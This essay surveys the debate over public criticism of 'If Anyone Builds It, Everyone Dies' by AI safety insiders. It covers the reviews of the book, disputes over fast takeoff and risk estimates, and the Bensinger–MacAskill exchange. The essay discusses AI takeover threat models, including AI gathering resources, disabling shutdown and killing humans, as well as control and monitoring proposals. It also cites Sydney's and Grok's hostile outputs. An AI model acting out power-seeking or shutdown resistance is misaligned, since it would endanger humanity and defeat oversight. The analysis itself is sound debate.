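# Should AI Safety Insiders Publicly Criticize "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"?

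## The book and the critical reviews by people who share its concern

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book for general readers that Little, Brown and Company published in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at practically every mental task, it will kill every human being. Some of the sharpest reviews came from allied critics, people who also think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their reviews set off a dispute about whether such public criticism weakens a warning the public needs or protects the credibility of the people giving it. The critics objected to quite different things, so the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what each of them wrote.

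Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but he soon came to see the danger and turned the institute towards averting it. Soares joined in 2014, became executive director a year later and is now its president. Much of the AI safety field grew out of two overlapping communities, the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and the rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writing on blogs such as LessWrong. In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier calls Yudkowsky the founder of the field but describes MIRI as increasingly isolated within it, because it regards most other safety researchers as deluded about the odds. That pessimism was public well before the book. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled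 Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

### The thesis and the global halt

The book's thesis, as quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Yudkowsky and Soares add that they are not exaggerating for effect. With these two qualifiers, which the title omits, the claim is conditional. It sets no date, and it allows that a far better science of AI might one day make superintelligence safe to build.

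In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), MIRI researcher Max Harms reproduces forecaster Peter Wildeford's summary of the book's argument. In Wildeford's summary, AI will surpass humans in general, as it already has in chess and Go. Developers train modern systems instead of designing their inner workings, so they cannot specify a system's goals. Training for general competence gives a system goals of its own, and nearly any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and remove whatever might switch it off. Humanity gets one chance to set the goals correctly, because if a system strong enough to take over has the wrong ones, nobody will be left to try again. The system causes human extinction as a side effect of pursuing its goals, without malice.

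Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make their main proposal, an enforced global halt to the development of superintelligence. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, compares the enforcement they want to that of nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Nobody could lawfully own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier points out that the largest training runs of 2025 used tens of thousands. The halt would also cover research that could lead to superintelligence, though the book's online supplement favours exceptions for medical AI under adequate oversight. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that governments unwilling to go so far at least build the capacity to halt later, which they consider a worthwhile but insufficient first step.

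They wrote for the public and policymakers, which affects how much some of the criticism matters. In Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), David Manheim notes that the book is non-technical by design and does not try to cover the last decade of research. A specialist can always find a debate that such a book leaves out. Collier admits this at the start of her review and says she cannot guess whether newcomers will find the book convincing.

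### Collier's objections

Collier is a rationalist who considers herself seriously worried about superintelligence. She mainly criticizes the book for not defending its most contested premise, fast takeoff, which is a rapid, sharp rise from below human ability to above it on most intellectual tasks. In MIRI's older writing, the cause is a feedback loop, often called an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI research and so produce still better AI researchers. Collier finds two sentences on this idea in the introduction and no real defence of it.

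Collier thinks the gap is serious because she reads the claim that humanity gets only one chance as resting on fast takeoff. If AI improves continuously, even quite quickly, researchers can study each generation of systems, make mistakes while the systems are too weak to do lasting harm, and apply what they learn to later ones. A sudden jump would make those lessons nearly worthless. Yudkowsky, who saw an earlier version of the review, replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Collier reports his reply and disagrees with it.

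Collier also complains that the conclusions have not changed since 2008. At that time Yudkowsky imagined AI as hand-written code and doubted that neural networks had much potential, a mistake he has since acknowledged. Companies instead built neural networks trained on human writing, and their progress has followed fairly predictable trends. Collier's best example is the book's second chapter, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will have alien values because developers grow AIs rather than craft them. Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would shift violently as it improved itself into a superintelligence. If that older argument is sound, and Soares still held it in 2022, then it hardly matters how companies build their present systems, and the chapter's purpose is unclear.

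Mowshowitz, who reviewed the book very positively, answers that Yudkowsky and Soares considered the new facts and concluded that the outcome would be the same. That position is coherent, since an argument about any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system should still hold if the architecture changes. But it is a better answer to the charge that they are stubborn than to the charge that their argument is muddled, because a newcomer who finishes the second chapter still cannot tell whether the danger comes from how companies train AI or from superintelligence itself.

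Collier's third complaint is that the thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". The book's example of an AI growing into an alien shape is "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a New York Times journalist's marriage. Collier does not find a jealous outburst very alien. She adds that developers have since made such hostility vanishingly rare, in products that had hundreds of millions of weekly users by September 2025, and that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this. She agrees with them that the fixes may well fail on more capable and autonomous systems. But she objects to their using the faults of present AI as evidence of danger while treating present AI as no guide to the future when they discuss remedies.

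The record since Sydney is mixed. Piper points to Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and to chatbots that discouraged suicidal young people from seeking help, and infers that companies still cannot reliably get the behaviour they want, even when bad publicity gives them strong reason to try. She also notes that an AI asked for two plus two answers four every time. Present systems therefore offer some support to both sides, and Piper finished the book as uncertain as she began about whether developers can shape what an AI wants.

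Collier says "details matter" in reply to people who would embrace the book simply because it draws attention to the risk. She thinks the chip limit follows from a specific scenario, in which a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter can rewrite its own code so effectively that the amount of hardware it runs on hardly matters. Even a small unmonitored cluster would then be a threat. Many other safety researchers expect several competing AIs to grow more capable over years, with chances to catch them misbehaving, so they consider testing and monitoring very valuable. Collier writes that to mainstream safety organisations, the MIRI position means giving up valuable work for policies that governments cannot implement and that would wreck the world economy if they did. Harms asks how these policies would do that. Eight such chips cost over $200,000 and belong in data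 centres, so few people would notice the limit, and existing AI tools could stay in use. Forgoing the gains from future AI would leave the world poorer than it might have been, but that would fall short of an economic collapse.

### Whether the argument needs fast takeoff

Harms's main reply concerns takeoff. He asks whether each step in Wildeford's summary requires an intelligence explosion. He thinks speed is irrelevant to the claims that AI will surpass humans, that its inner workings are opaque, that training will not make it kind and that it will seek power. He also points to the fictional scenario in the middle of the book, which Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote around an AI that cannot improve itself much and does not become vastly superintelligent until long after humanity has lost control. They also say they could have told the same story with thousands of AIs instead of one.

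On the claim that there is only one chance, Harms thinks Collier confuses whether existing knowledge is relevant with whether there can be a second attempt. He compares a superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Everything engineers know about spacecraft is relevant to deflecting it, but they get one attempt because a miss is global, lethal and irreversible. Research on today's AI can likewise be useful and still fall short. Harms grants that a long, slow period of living with weaker systems would help, but he argues that its failures would be failures at an easier task. Researchers can learn only so much about an AI that can seize power from one that tries but cannot. He also denies that continuous progress has to be slow. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Collier cites in support of her view, extrapolates existing trends to an intelligence explosion.

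Harms is right that the danger does not depend on fast takeoff, but the book's prediction of near-certain death is harder to justify without it. The longer the world has capable but containable AI, the more chances there are for something to go better than the book predicts. Collier retreated to roughly this position in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, where she called the case maybe plausible without a discontinuity but not certain.

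### MacAskill's objections

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, posted a shorter review on X. He called AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals seize control from humanity, an enormously important risk. According to Mowshowitz, he also praised Yudkowsky and Soares for saying plainly what they believe. But he thought their arguments were bad, especially the parallel with evolution.

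The book compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar and sex because these helped them do so. Humans later invented artificial sweeteners and birth control, which satisfy those tastes without helping to pass on genes. An AI might likewise acquire desires that match its training only until it has new options. MacAskill accepts this as an illustration for lay readers but not as a measure of how hard the problem is. He argues that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to build a system that will pursue its intended goal in unfamiliar surroundings. They can test it in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail, and correct it in detail during training. They also have some ability to look inside it, and they can train against a desire for power, which evolution favoured.

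The book relies on evolution less than this criticism implies. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show that the link between what a process rewards and what the resulting mind wants is complicated. They argue separately that some of the complications are hard to detect or repair, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built further AIs. MacAskill's list is best read as a reply to the claim about detection and repair, and it has some force there. It is much weaker against problems that do not yet exist when the developers run their tests.

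He also distinguishes imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, but dislikes gambling, might prefer a guaranteed salary to an attempt at world conquest that could end with humans shutting it down. Mowshowitz finds this deeply confused, since the book's whole thesis is that imperfect alignment becomes catastrophic once an AI is superhuman. The disagreement is about how likely the AI would be to win. A salary would appeal to an AI that would probably lose a fight, but much less to one that would almost certainly win or that expects its owners to replace it.

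For that reason, MacAskill cares most about the stage between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, which he thinks the book skips. He proposes that humans align or control a system slightly below human level, use it to help align the next one, and repeat the process, learning more at each step about what the first superintelligence will be like. Mowshowitz objects that the book does not rely on a leap in capability. But even without a leap, MacAskill's proposal works only if each generation of AI is both trustworthy enough and capable enough to help align its successor before a competitor builds something stronger.

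MacAskill dismisses the global halt as extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful, since stopping the leaders would give laggards time to catch up and could leave more competitors in the race if development later resumed. He also says the halt distracts from technical and governance work that people could be doing now. Rob Bensinger of MIRI mistook this wording for opposition to government intervention in general. If governments are going to ban something, MacAskill would consider narrower targets, such as AI trained on long-horizon tasks. Mowshowitz does not endorse the halt either, but he thinks authors who believe it is necessary should say so, and he doubts that piecemeal bans would work technically.

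### Who recommended the book anyway

A reviewer could reject the book's thesis and still recommend the book. Buck Shlegeris, who once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares and now runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the clearest case. He is sympathetic to the thesis with its qualifiers but objects that the book keeps slipping into the version without them. He argues that the unqualified version also requires assuming that nothing will change the outcome before superintelligence arrives. By then powerful AI may have been in use for years, and researchers may be far better at catching its misbehaviour. He finds almost nothing in the book on this point, and he prefers incremental measures to the book's proposed halt. But he considered the first two parts the best available explanation of the basic danger for a general audience, so he was happy to recommend the book to lay readers,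 with the advice to skip the last part.

Other reviewers mixed praise and criticism in different proportions. Collier reports that the blogger Scott Alexander recommended the book to general readers, though he was much less certain of its main premise than its authors were. Wildeford found it overconfident and worried about the downsides of stopping AI development, but called it "a much-needed missing piece". The physicist Michael Nielsen gave it five stars despite finding significant holes in its central argument. His chief objection was that even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would be destabilizing at best, so on that point he was more pessimistic than the book. Transformer's *Book Review* described the style as a bigger problem than the content and called the writing smug, whereas Shlegeris enjoyed it.

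Piper came close to endorsing the book's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. She wrote that the book assumes, with little defense, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. She found the book important, exasperating, and not very good. But she also wrote that it is outrageous for anyone even to be trying to build a superintelligence, and that a democratic society has no reason to let companies do it.

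Darren McKee shared the concern but was less enthusiastic about the book. He called it decent but not the best introduction for a curious layperson. He thought it was too short for so large a claim, used parables about aliens where everyday examples would have reached more people, and hardly explained how the halt could happen. McKee disclosed that he wrote *Uncontrollable*, a rival introduction to AI risk, which he considers better. Collier recommended Yudkowsky's old blog posts to newcomers, writing that they would at least find the real argument there.

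## The argument that allied criticism misleads the public

An allied critic can write a review in which every sentence is true and still mislead readers about what the critic believes. Suppose someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 10% spends a whole review explaining why Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown it to be nearly certain. Although the reviewer disputes only the degree of danger, a newcomer may conclude that experts doubt the danger exists, and may then see less reason to press governments or companies to address it.

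A commenter under *The title is reasonable*, Raymond Arnold's 2025 defence of the book on LessWrong, gave one of the fullest accounts of this mechanism. The commenter argued that most people who could act would much rather believe that they need not make any sacrifice. They turn any hedged message into "there's a bunch of expert disagreement" and carry on as before. The commenter also thought that practically every serious person in the debate wants some kind of action that requires sacrifice. If so, a critic who reassures readers leaves them with a less accurate picture by the critic's own standards, and the complaint is about accuracy as well as tactics.

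The complaint predates the book. The post *Lying is cowardice not strategy* accuses many people in AI safety of misdirecting everyone else by keeping their real fears to themselves while stating other beliefs "more saliently".

Experiments can test whether hearing experts disagree makes people less willing to act. The dispute over the reviews was mostly about how much the critics really agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, and about what readers take away from a critical review.

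### A worked example

Even a careful reader could misread a review this way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 200 possible reviewers, half of whom think AI takeover is a serious danger. A reader who knows nothing else about a reviewer would put the chance that the reviewer is worried at 50%. Suppose also that 50 of the worried reviewers and 80 of the unworried ones would write a purely negative review of the book. When the reader sees such a review, it could have come from any of 130 people, 50 of whom are worried, so the reader's estimate falls to 38%.

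Suppose instead that the review affirms the danger before making the same criticisms. The other 50 worried reviewers would write that way, but only 5 of the unworried ones would. The reader's estimate of the chance that the reviewer is worried rises to 50 in 55, or 91%.

Most of the gap between 38% and 91% comes from the affirmation. The negative review lowers the estimate by only 12 points, so on these numbers the main harm in omitting the affirmation is a missed chance to inform the reader.

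The result also depends on what the reader already knows. A reader who is 95% sure that the reviewer is worried, perhaps from years of reading the same forum, drops only to 92% after a purely negative review. The same review can therefore be harmless on LessWrong and misleading on X. A worried reviewer who doesn't affirm the danger also misleads readers more as the affirmation becomes more common. If 90 of the 100 worried reviewers affirmed the danger first, a reader who saw a review without the affirmation would put the chance that its author was worried at only 11%.

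The example covers only what the reader thinks the reviewer believes, not how much the reader's own view of AI would change.

### Asteroids, prisoners and the Shanghai Communiqué

In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Aella, whom he calls a biased source. Aella imagines a book about an asteroid heading for Earth. The author's fellow scientists accept the trajectory but publish essays complaining that he never addressed their objection that the asteroid is 20% slower. Aella wanted more reviewers to begin by saying that they too are very worried about the asteroid, that they are glad someone is telling the public, and that specialists like them are not the intended readers. They could then criticize the book as they liked.

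Collier opened with the point about intended readers, but by the end of that paragraph she had called the book significantly less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, came much closer to what Aella wanted. He began with eight points of agreement, including that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that governments should be more concerned, before arguing that things are "not nearly as worrying" as the book makes out. Mowshowitz thought several of Marcus's arguments were plainly wrong but still praised the review for concentrating on what matters.

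A LessWrong post reviewing the reviews compares the danger from AI with two risks its author had taken. Riding a motorcycle for a year carried about a 1 in 800 risk of death, and sailing across an ocean about 1 in 10,000. Almost everyone the writer knew in AI put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 1 in 20, which is forty times the motorcycle risk. The writer found it weird that people who believed this did not start by saying that the situation is insane, even if they immediately added that they were more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares.

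The post's model for cooperation was the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 joint statement with which the United States and China broke a diplomatic freeze of more than twenty years. The two governments stated their disagreements openly, but the author credits their success to a focus on what they agreed about. The comparison is loose, since both governments drafted the communiqué and the reviewers did not help write the book. Soares drew a different lesson in the comments. He thought people should tell a broad audience what they themselves believe, and build on areas of agreement when trying to work together.

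Another commenter there told a parable in which a prisoner of war overhears the guards planning to march everyone out at dawn on Thursday, make them dig a ditch and shoot them in the back. His friend objects that the guards would surely aim for the head, that the ditch is unnecessary and that Friday is more likely. The commenter wrote that the friend makes some good points and is obviously off his rocker.

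Both stories assume that the experts agree on what is coming and differ only over details. That was true of some critics. One commenter had assumed the book's argument was entirely correct and reviewed only its presentation, and later half regretted not having stated that assumption. Collier, however, disagreed with the argument itself. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she wrote that she accepted only that current techniques might fail, not that they *necessarily* will. Someone who doubts that the danger is certain has good reason to say so before others take drastic action.

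The parable's author made a better argument when another commenter accused them of giving up on strict truthfulness. They replied that a commitment to saying only true things does not determine *which* true things to say. A reviewer could write almost endlessly about what a book gets wrong or what it gets right, so they have to choose a balance, and readers will draw conclusions from that balance. This applies to critics with deep disagreements as much as to those with quibbles.

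In a comment on Arnold's post, Soares called it "surprising and sad" that so many effective altruists and rationalists were declining to promote the book because it did not do justice to their own plans and theories. He wished they had taken the opportunity to say that the status quo is insane and the world should stop, and he thought it was great that some had. One critic replied that he had never heard anyone give such a reason. Another said their reluctance had little to do with the book's contents. They were unsure whether making Yudkowsky and Soares more prominent as representatives of the cause would help.

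The second critic's exchange with Soares is a small example of the misreading. Some people in the field argue that an AI that had seized power might spare some humans because distant civilisations would give it something in return. Soares had heard this argument so often that he thought it was a serious source of optimism among allied critics. The critic explained that it was not. They expected a takeover to kill most people, gave it roughly a 30% chance of killing literally everyone, and thought it would destroy most of the value of the future either way. They raised the argument only because it makes "everyone dies" inaccurate. Soares apologised and said he had changed his view. A specialist who had discussed the point with these people many times had still mistaken a correction for reassurance, so a newcomer could easily do the same.

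Sceptics can also use such reviews. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen dismissed the book, without naming it, by linking to negative reviews, including MacAskill's and Collier's. But Cowen was not an undecided reader, and the links do not show that either review changed anyone's mind.

### MacAskill and Bensinger

MacAskill's review led to the most detailed dispute over what a critic had conveyed. Bensinger replied in a long post on LessWrong and the EA Forum that, as far as he could tell, MacAskill agreed that developers were racing to build AI that threatens the whole world, and was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen".

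Bensinger listed what he thought MacAskill must believe: researchers would solve alignment with the help of AI assistants too weak to be dangerous; progress would stay gradual enough to leave time for this; even the least careful companies would be careful enough, or the others would somehow restrain them; and whoever ended up with superintelligence would use it wisely. Bensinger doubted that anyone could be more than 90% sure of all this, which left at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. He wrote that nobody would let their family board a plane with those odds, and that anyone forced to, because it was the last flight out of a war zone, would be loud about how dire things were. MacAskill did not sound like that, and others in the debate call this a missing mood, meaning that a reviewer believes in the danger but writes without alarm.

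Bensinger based much of his reading on the passage in which MacAskill dismissed the global halt. MacAskill was answering the book's demand that it become illegal everywhere for AI companies to charge ahead as they have been doing. Bensinger took him to be rejecting almost any government restriction on the race, including compute monitoring, in which governments track who holds large numbers of AI chips.

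Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this put too much weight on a single paragraph. He agreed that the words literally implied "a kind of crazy worldview", but he was confident that MacAskill meant to reject only a crude worldwide ban starting now. Shlegeris and his Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt also said that Bensinger had misread the review. Shlegeris at first thought Bensinger's summary was a ridiculous straw man, but later concluded that Bensinger was genuinely confused. He asked what Bensinger had made of MacAskill's line that the risk of AI takeover is "enormously important".

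Bensinger said he had barely noticed the line. He had read it mainly as MacAskill's way of signalling that he was not an outright sceptic, which would give his criticism more force. Bensinger thought it might even have been a polite way to describe a one-in-ten-thousand risk. He also still half thought of MacAskill as someone unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. In terms of the worked example, he treated the affirmation as something an unworried reviewer might easily write. If 40 of the 100 unworried reviewers would include such a sentence, against 50 of the 100 worried ones, reading it raises the estimated chance that a reviewer is worried only from 50% to 56%.

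MacAskill replied that Bensinger had indeed misunderstood him. He put the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and favoured an "everything and the kitchen sink" response, with many technical and political measures that each help a little. He supported compute monitoring. He expected AI to speed up AI research massively, and called managing this the key challenge. He conceded that he had worded the sentence on governance poorly. He was also somewhat sympathetic to the complaint about mood, since many readers would not know his wider views, and he was happy to say that the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable and that the current situation is crazy. But he had seen people on Twitter suggest that "we should be uniting rather than disagreeing", which he called "a bad road to go down".

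One interpretation of Bensinger's summary is that the review misled even an expert. Bensinger follows these debates for a living, while most of the review's more than 100,000 views presumably came from people with less context. He expected most of those readers to conclude that MacAskill was fairly content with how things are going. Another interpretation is that Bensinger misread a plain text. Shlegeris asked AI models to compare the summary with the review, and they judged the summary inaccurate and unfair. He thought MIRI staff often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "plan Y guarantees that this will be fine".

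Neither side has much evidence about ordinary readers. Unlike most readers, Bensinger had a stake in the book and already had an impression of its critic. Shlegeris had talked to MacAskill about these questions. The AI models were checking a summary against a text, which differs from skimming a post on X and forming an impression.

Bensinger was wrong to discount MacAskill's statement that he took the danger seriously. But the review was at fault on policy, because nobody could have learned from it that MacAskill supports compute monitoring or wants the option of a slowdown. One participant in the discussion would have felt "dramatically more positive" about the review if MacAskill had just added one sentence endorsing that option.

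Such a sentence could mislead in the other direction, though. In the same reply, MacAskill wrote that he goes back and forth on the present pace of AI development but currently leans towards thinking that speeding it up is mildly good, partly because society would recognize the problem earlier. A reader who learned only that he values the option to slow down would probably think his views are much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's than they are.

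### What critics were asked to do

Soares worried that when an expert disputes only the odds of some technical plan, onlookers think the expert is denying that the situation is reckless. He asked people with a broad audience to counter that misunderstanding. Hardly anyone asked the critics to stay silent, and Soares said he was not pressuring people to hide disagreements, which he said would be silly.

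Arnold wanted somewhat more restraint. He invited people to disagree where appropriate, but not to give the book a hard time for "lame pedantic reasons" or to distance themselves from it awkwardly unless the point really mattered. He wrote this at five in the morning and did not entirely stand by it. A commenter objected that small errors add up and that people should keep track of them, especially when a community starts to discourage it. Arnold declined to press anyone to cooperate with a media campaign they thought was wrong.

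Another proposal was to keep the quibbles on LessWrong and campaign everywhere else. At least one critic already did roughly this, recommending the book to acquaintances and saving the objections for the forum. The person who wrote the prisoners parable doubted that many others kept the two apart, and was disappointed that the one sizable community close to MIRI spent its time on fine points. A third commenter answered that LessWrong is not an activist community and should not become one. Outsiders also read the forum. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone who had not thought much about AI risk, picked up the book after reading Scott Alexander's review, and then went to LessWrong to see what people there thought of it.

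One commenter argued that anyone who sees a 5% or 20% chance of extinction should sound the alarm as loudly as MIRI does, or perhaps 75% as loudly, because concern should not shrink in proportion to the estimate. Another, who claimed some sense of how Washington works, strongly suspected that officials who truly believed in a 25% chance would send in the FBI. That commenter was close to commissioning a poll of national security officials on which measures they would support at each level of risk. If that suspicion is right, the difference between a 25% and a 98% chance matters far less to governments than it does to people on LessWrong.

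The difference in risk estimates still matters a good deal to the people being asked to join in. One commenter argued that someone who expects a 30% chance of dystopia disagrees with someone who is 98% certain of doom, and will not back the same enforcement. The commenter compared grouping them together to treating a person who wants 10% less immigration for economic reasons as an ally of one who wants none for racial reasons. Others denied that a 5% risk justifies a halt, given what AI might do for people who will otherwise die of something else. Another objection drew on Yudkowsky's own "death with dignity" post, where he warned against stepping sideways into a more comfortable imaginary world. The commenter who raised it thought that acting as if MIRI were right about everything, just to be safe, would be the same mistake.

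The easiest request for a critic to meet is to state agreement first, as Aella and the post on the reviews called for. This takes a few sentences, and the critic can keep every objection. Piper began her review by saying that the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct, and a critic who thinks it is not can still answer her directly. For someone with MacAskill's views, an honest opening would say that the chance of takeover is between 1% and 10%, that this is far too high, that governments should monitor chips and prepare to slow AI development, and that a global halt now is the wrong demand.

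## The argument that open criticism protects credibility

Some allied critics thought their objections helped the cause. A warning works only if people believe whoever gives it, and these critics feared that a book that overstated its case would damage trust in the whole field. They also worried that outsiders would assume everyone in the field shared Yudkowsky and Soares's position, and they expected public debate to expose mistakes sooner.

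### The price of overclaiming

Ryan Greenblatt made the fullest case about trust in the comments on *The title is reasonable*. He objected to overclaiming, which means stating a conclusion more confidently than its supporting arguments justify. He argued that careful readers test a long argument by checking a piece of it, and dismiss the rest if that piece looks weak or motivated. People who already know something about AI, and who might have been sympathetic or at least indifferent, turn hostile when they meet a bad argument made confidently. Greenblatt especially regrets losing employees of AI companies, because he thinks even a small increase in their concern would reduce the risk substantially. Overclaiming also keeps would-be allies out of the coalition, including Greenblatt himself, who agrees with large parts of the book but could not honestly endorse it without caveats.

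Greenblatt's main example was the word "everyone". He doubts that an AI that had seized power would kill every human, because sparing them would take so few resources. He estimated that leaving the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by between a week and a year, and that each year of delay would lose it about one part in three billion of the resources it could eventually reach. For a person worth $1 million, that would be like losing a fraction of a penny. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss. Greenblatt does not think this matters much for what anyone should do, since a takeover would be a disaster either way, so he was puzzled that MIRI argued the point at all. Yudkowsky and Soares could have written that a takeover would kill at least billions of people and that experts disagree about whether it would kill everyone.

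Soares replied that the AI would need some reason to make even a tiny sacrifice, and that nobody knows how to give it one. He also uses "death" broadly, to include outcomes where an AI keeps creatures related to us as dogs are to wolves, or sells digital copies of people to aliens. He thought making exceptions for such cases would only confuse a general reader. But Greenblatt expects some people to be alive in the ordinary sense after most AI takeovers.

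A review in the newsletter Changing Lanes is a fair test of Greenblatt's prediction about careful readers. The reviewer treats the book's case as one that fails if any step fails. He found many of the arguments strong, but he rejected the conclusion because he thought the third chapter, in roughly 2,500 words, failed to show that a capable AI must come to want anything. He still wrote that powerful, opaque AI systems are a serious matter. He was harsher about the jokes, such as calling a nuclear holocaust "a bad day", which he expected to put off the officials the book is meant to reach. One of his readers was less sure, since politicians now spend so much time on Twitter themselves.

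Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, objected more to the book's confidence than to any one argument. He had not finished it, but he took Yudkowsky and Soares to be defending a risk of death above 98%. He considers a risk above 20% highly defensible, and enough to support many of the same conclusions. Anyone who claims 98% has to show that the combined chance of all the ways things might go better is no more than 2%. If there are five independent ways, each with a 5% chance of saving us, the chance that at least one works is 23%, which leaves a 77% risk. That is still appalling, but a thoughtful reader who had expected a defence of 98% would notice the difference.

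The calculation assumes that each way would be enough by itself, and defenders of the book dispute this. A reviewer called Nostream put the risk at 10% to 20% and thought that accepting any one of several objections was enough to lower the estimate. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz replies that breaking one dangerous chain does not make the world safe if there are others. Arnold likewise praises the book for its fallback arguments, because a reader who rejects three reasons for expecting disaster still faces a fourth. When Arnold pressed Nanda to name the step he rejected, Nanda said that no single step was his true objection. He thought the whole subject was too complicated, and the evidence too thin, for anyone to be that sure.

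Nanda is right that the lower figure would justify a great deal. Mowshowitz wrote that if he held Nostream's views, he would want nobody to build superintelligence for a while, if there were a way to arrange it. But a global halt, the book's main proposal, would be harder to defend at 20% than at 98%, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need a different argument for it. Collier argued in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that believing doom is inevitable leads to profoundly different actions from believing it is possible. If doom is only possible, people have to weigh one risk against another and consider how future AI systems might help.

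Another commenter on Arnold's post worried about how certainty affects individual readers. This person knew many smart, caring people who had put their lives on hold, or made what the commenter considered seriously bad decisions, because they expected superintelligence either to kill them or to bring a guaranteed utopia.

### Arnold's defence of the title

Arnold replied that people were conflating different complaints. He answered the charge of exaggeration by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares believe their title, as years of consistent writing show. Their online supplement compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison. Someone who shouts this isn't denying that a brilliant doctor might save the friend. As for overconfidence, Arnold is only about 60% sure that everyone would die and 80% sure that the result would be an unrecoverable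 catastrophe, but he sees no obvious mistake in the reasoning that made Yudkowsky and Soares more confident.

He also suspected that many critics agreed with the core thesis, including its qualifiers, without realizing it. For example, expecting to survive because the science of AI will improve dramatically is consistent with the thesis.

Greenblatt called this a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a narrower one when challenged. Like Shlegeris, he thought the book went beyond its qualified thesis. He read it as claiming that everyone will die on the current trajectory unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. He expects AI systems to do an enormous amount of research before anyone builds a superintelligence, so the methods used by then may differ greatly from today's. Arnold conceded that his phrasing was somewhat open to the motte-and-bailey charge,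 but insisted that ordinary progress at current rates would not meet the book's standard.

One defender of the book went further in an exchange with Collier and called the narrow reading "dumb", arguing that what matters is how good alignment techniques will be when superintelligence arrives. The same person agreed that the book does not establish certain death, and would be skeptical of any reader who became as confident as Yudkowsky just from reading it. That is very close to Nanda and Greenblatt's position, except that the defender didn't expect the book to be a watertight proof.

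Arnold also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares have already tried the alternative, spending about eight years toning down their message because people kept telling them they were bad at public relations. As they see it, OpenAI then co-opted effective altruism and launched a race that made the danger much worse. MIRI now says plainly what it believes, partly hoping to earn a reputation for candour, which it could not do if people suspected it of adjusting its beliefs to suit the audience. Both sides are therefore appealing to credibility. The history is weak evidence, however, because nothing in Arnold's account shows that bluntness would have prevented the race.

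He was less firm about the title. He said "maybe" a milder one would have been wiser, such as "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", which more of the field could have endorsed. One commenter had already avoided the problem by recommending the book as "IABI", an abbreviation that omits "Everyone Dies".

Mowshowitz agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but he thinks the mistake is reasonable in context and that their arguments do not rely on it. He believes that fear for credibility or respectability lies behind many of the attacks, and he urges anyone with that motive to examine it hard. His clearest target is a Twitter thread by Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Mowshowitz complains that Robinson argued from modesty and from what other people believe, and hardly addressed whether the book was right.

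That is a fair challenge to someone who objects only to how the book makes the field look. It is not an answer to Greenblatt or Nanda, who explain why they think the claim itself is too strong. It also does not apply to Collier, who ended her review by admitting that she cares more about whether the book's arguments are solid than whether it raises awareness.

### A donor who thought AI safety meant stopping AI

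MacAskill worried about people who never read the arguments closely enough to find a flaw. In his reply to Bensinger, he described a conversation from the previous year in which he tried to persuade a potential donor to start giving. This person took AI takeover very seriously and had enough money to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation was "a total misfire", because the potential donor equated AI safety with stopping AI development. They were sure this would never happen, and it annoyed them to hear what they considered such a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that a TIME article by Yudkowsky was a big factor.

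MacAskill feared that the book would spread the same confusion. He asked an AI model, GPT-5 Pro, how readers would remember it, and the model's summary began "A 'shut-it-all-down-now' manifesto". Some readers might then neglect measures that are easier to achieve. Others might accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so heavily that a small group could use it to seize power. Others might give up because they conclude that only a decades-long international ban could save them and that it will never come. He thinks some people have given up over climate change in a similar way. MacAskill added that the danger of defeatism does not justify misleading people about one's views. Overall, he was agnostic about whether the book's message does more good than harm.

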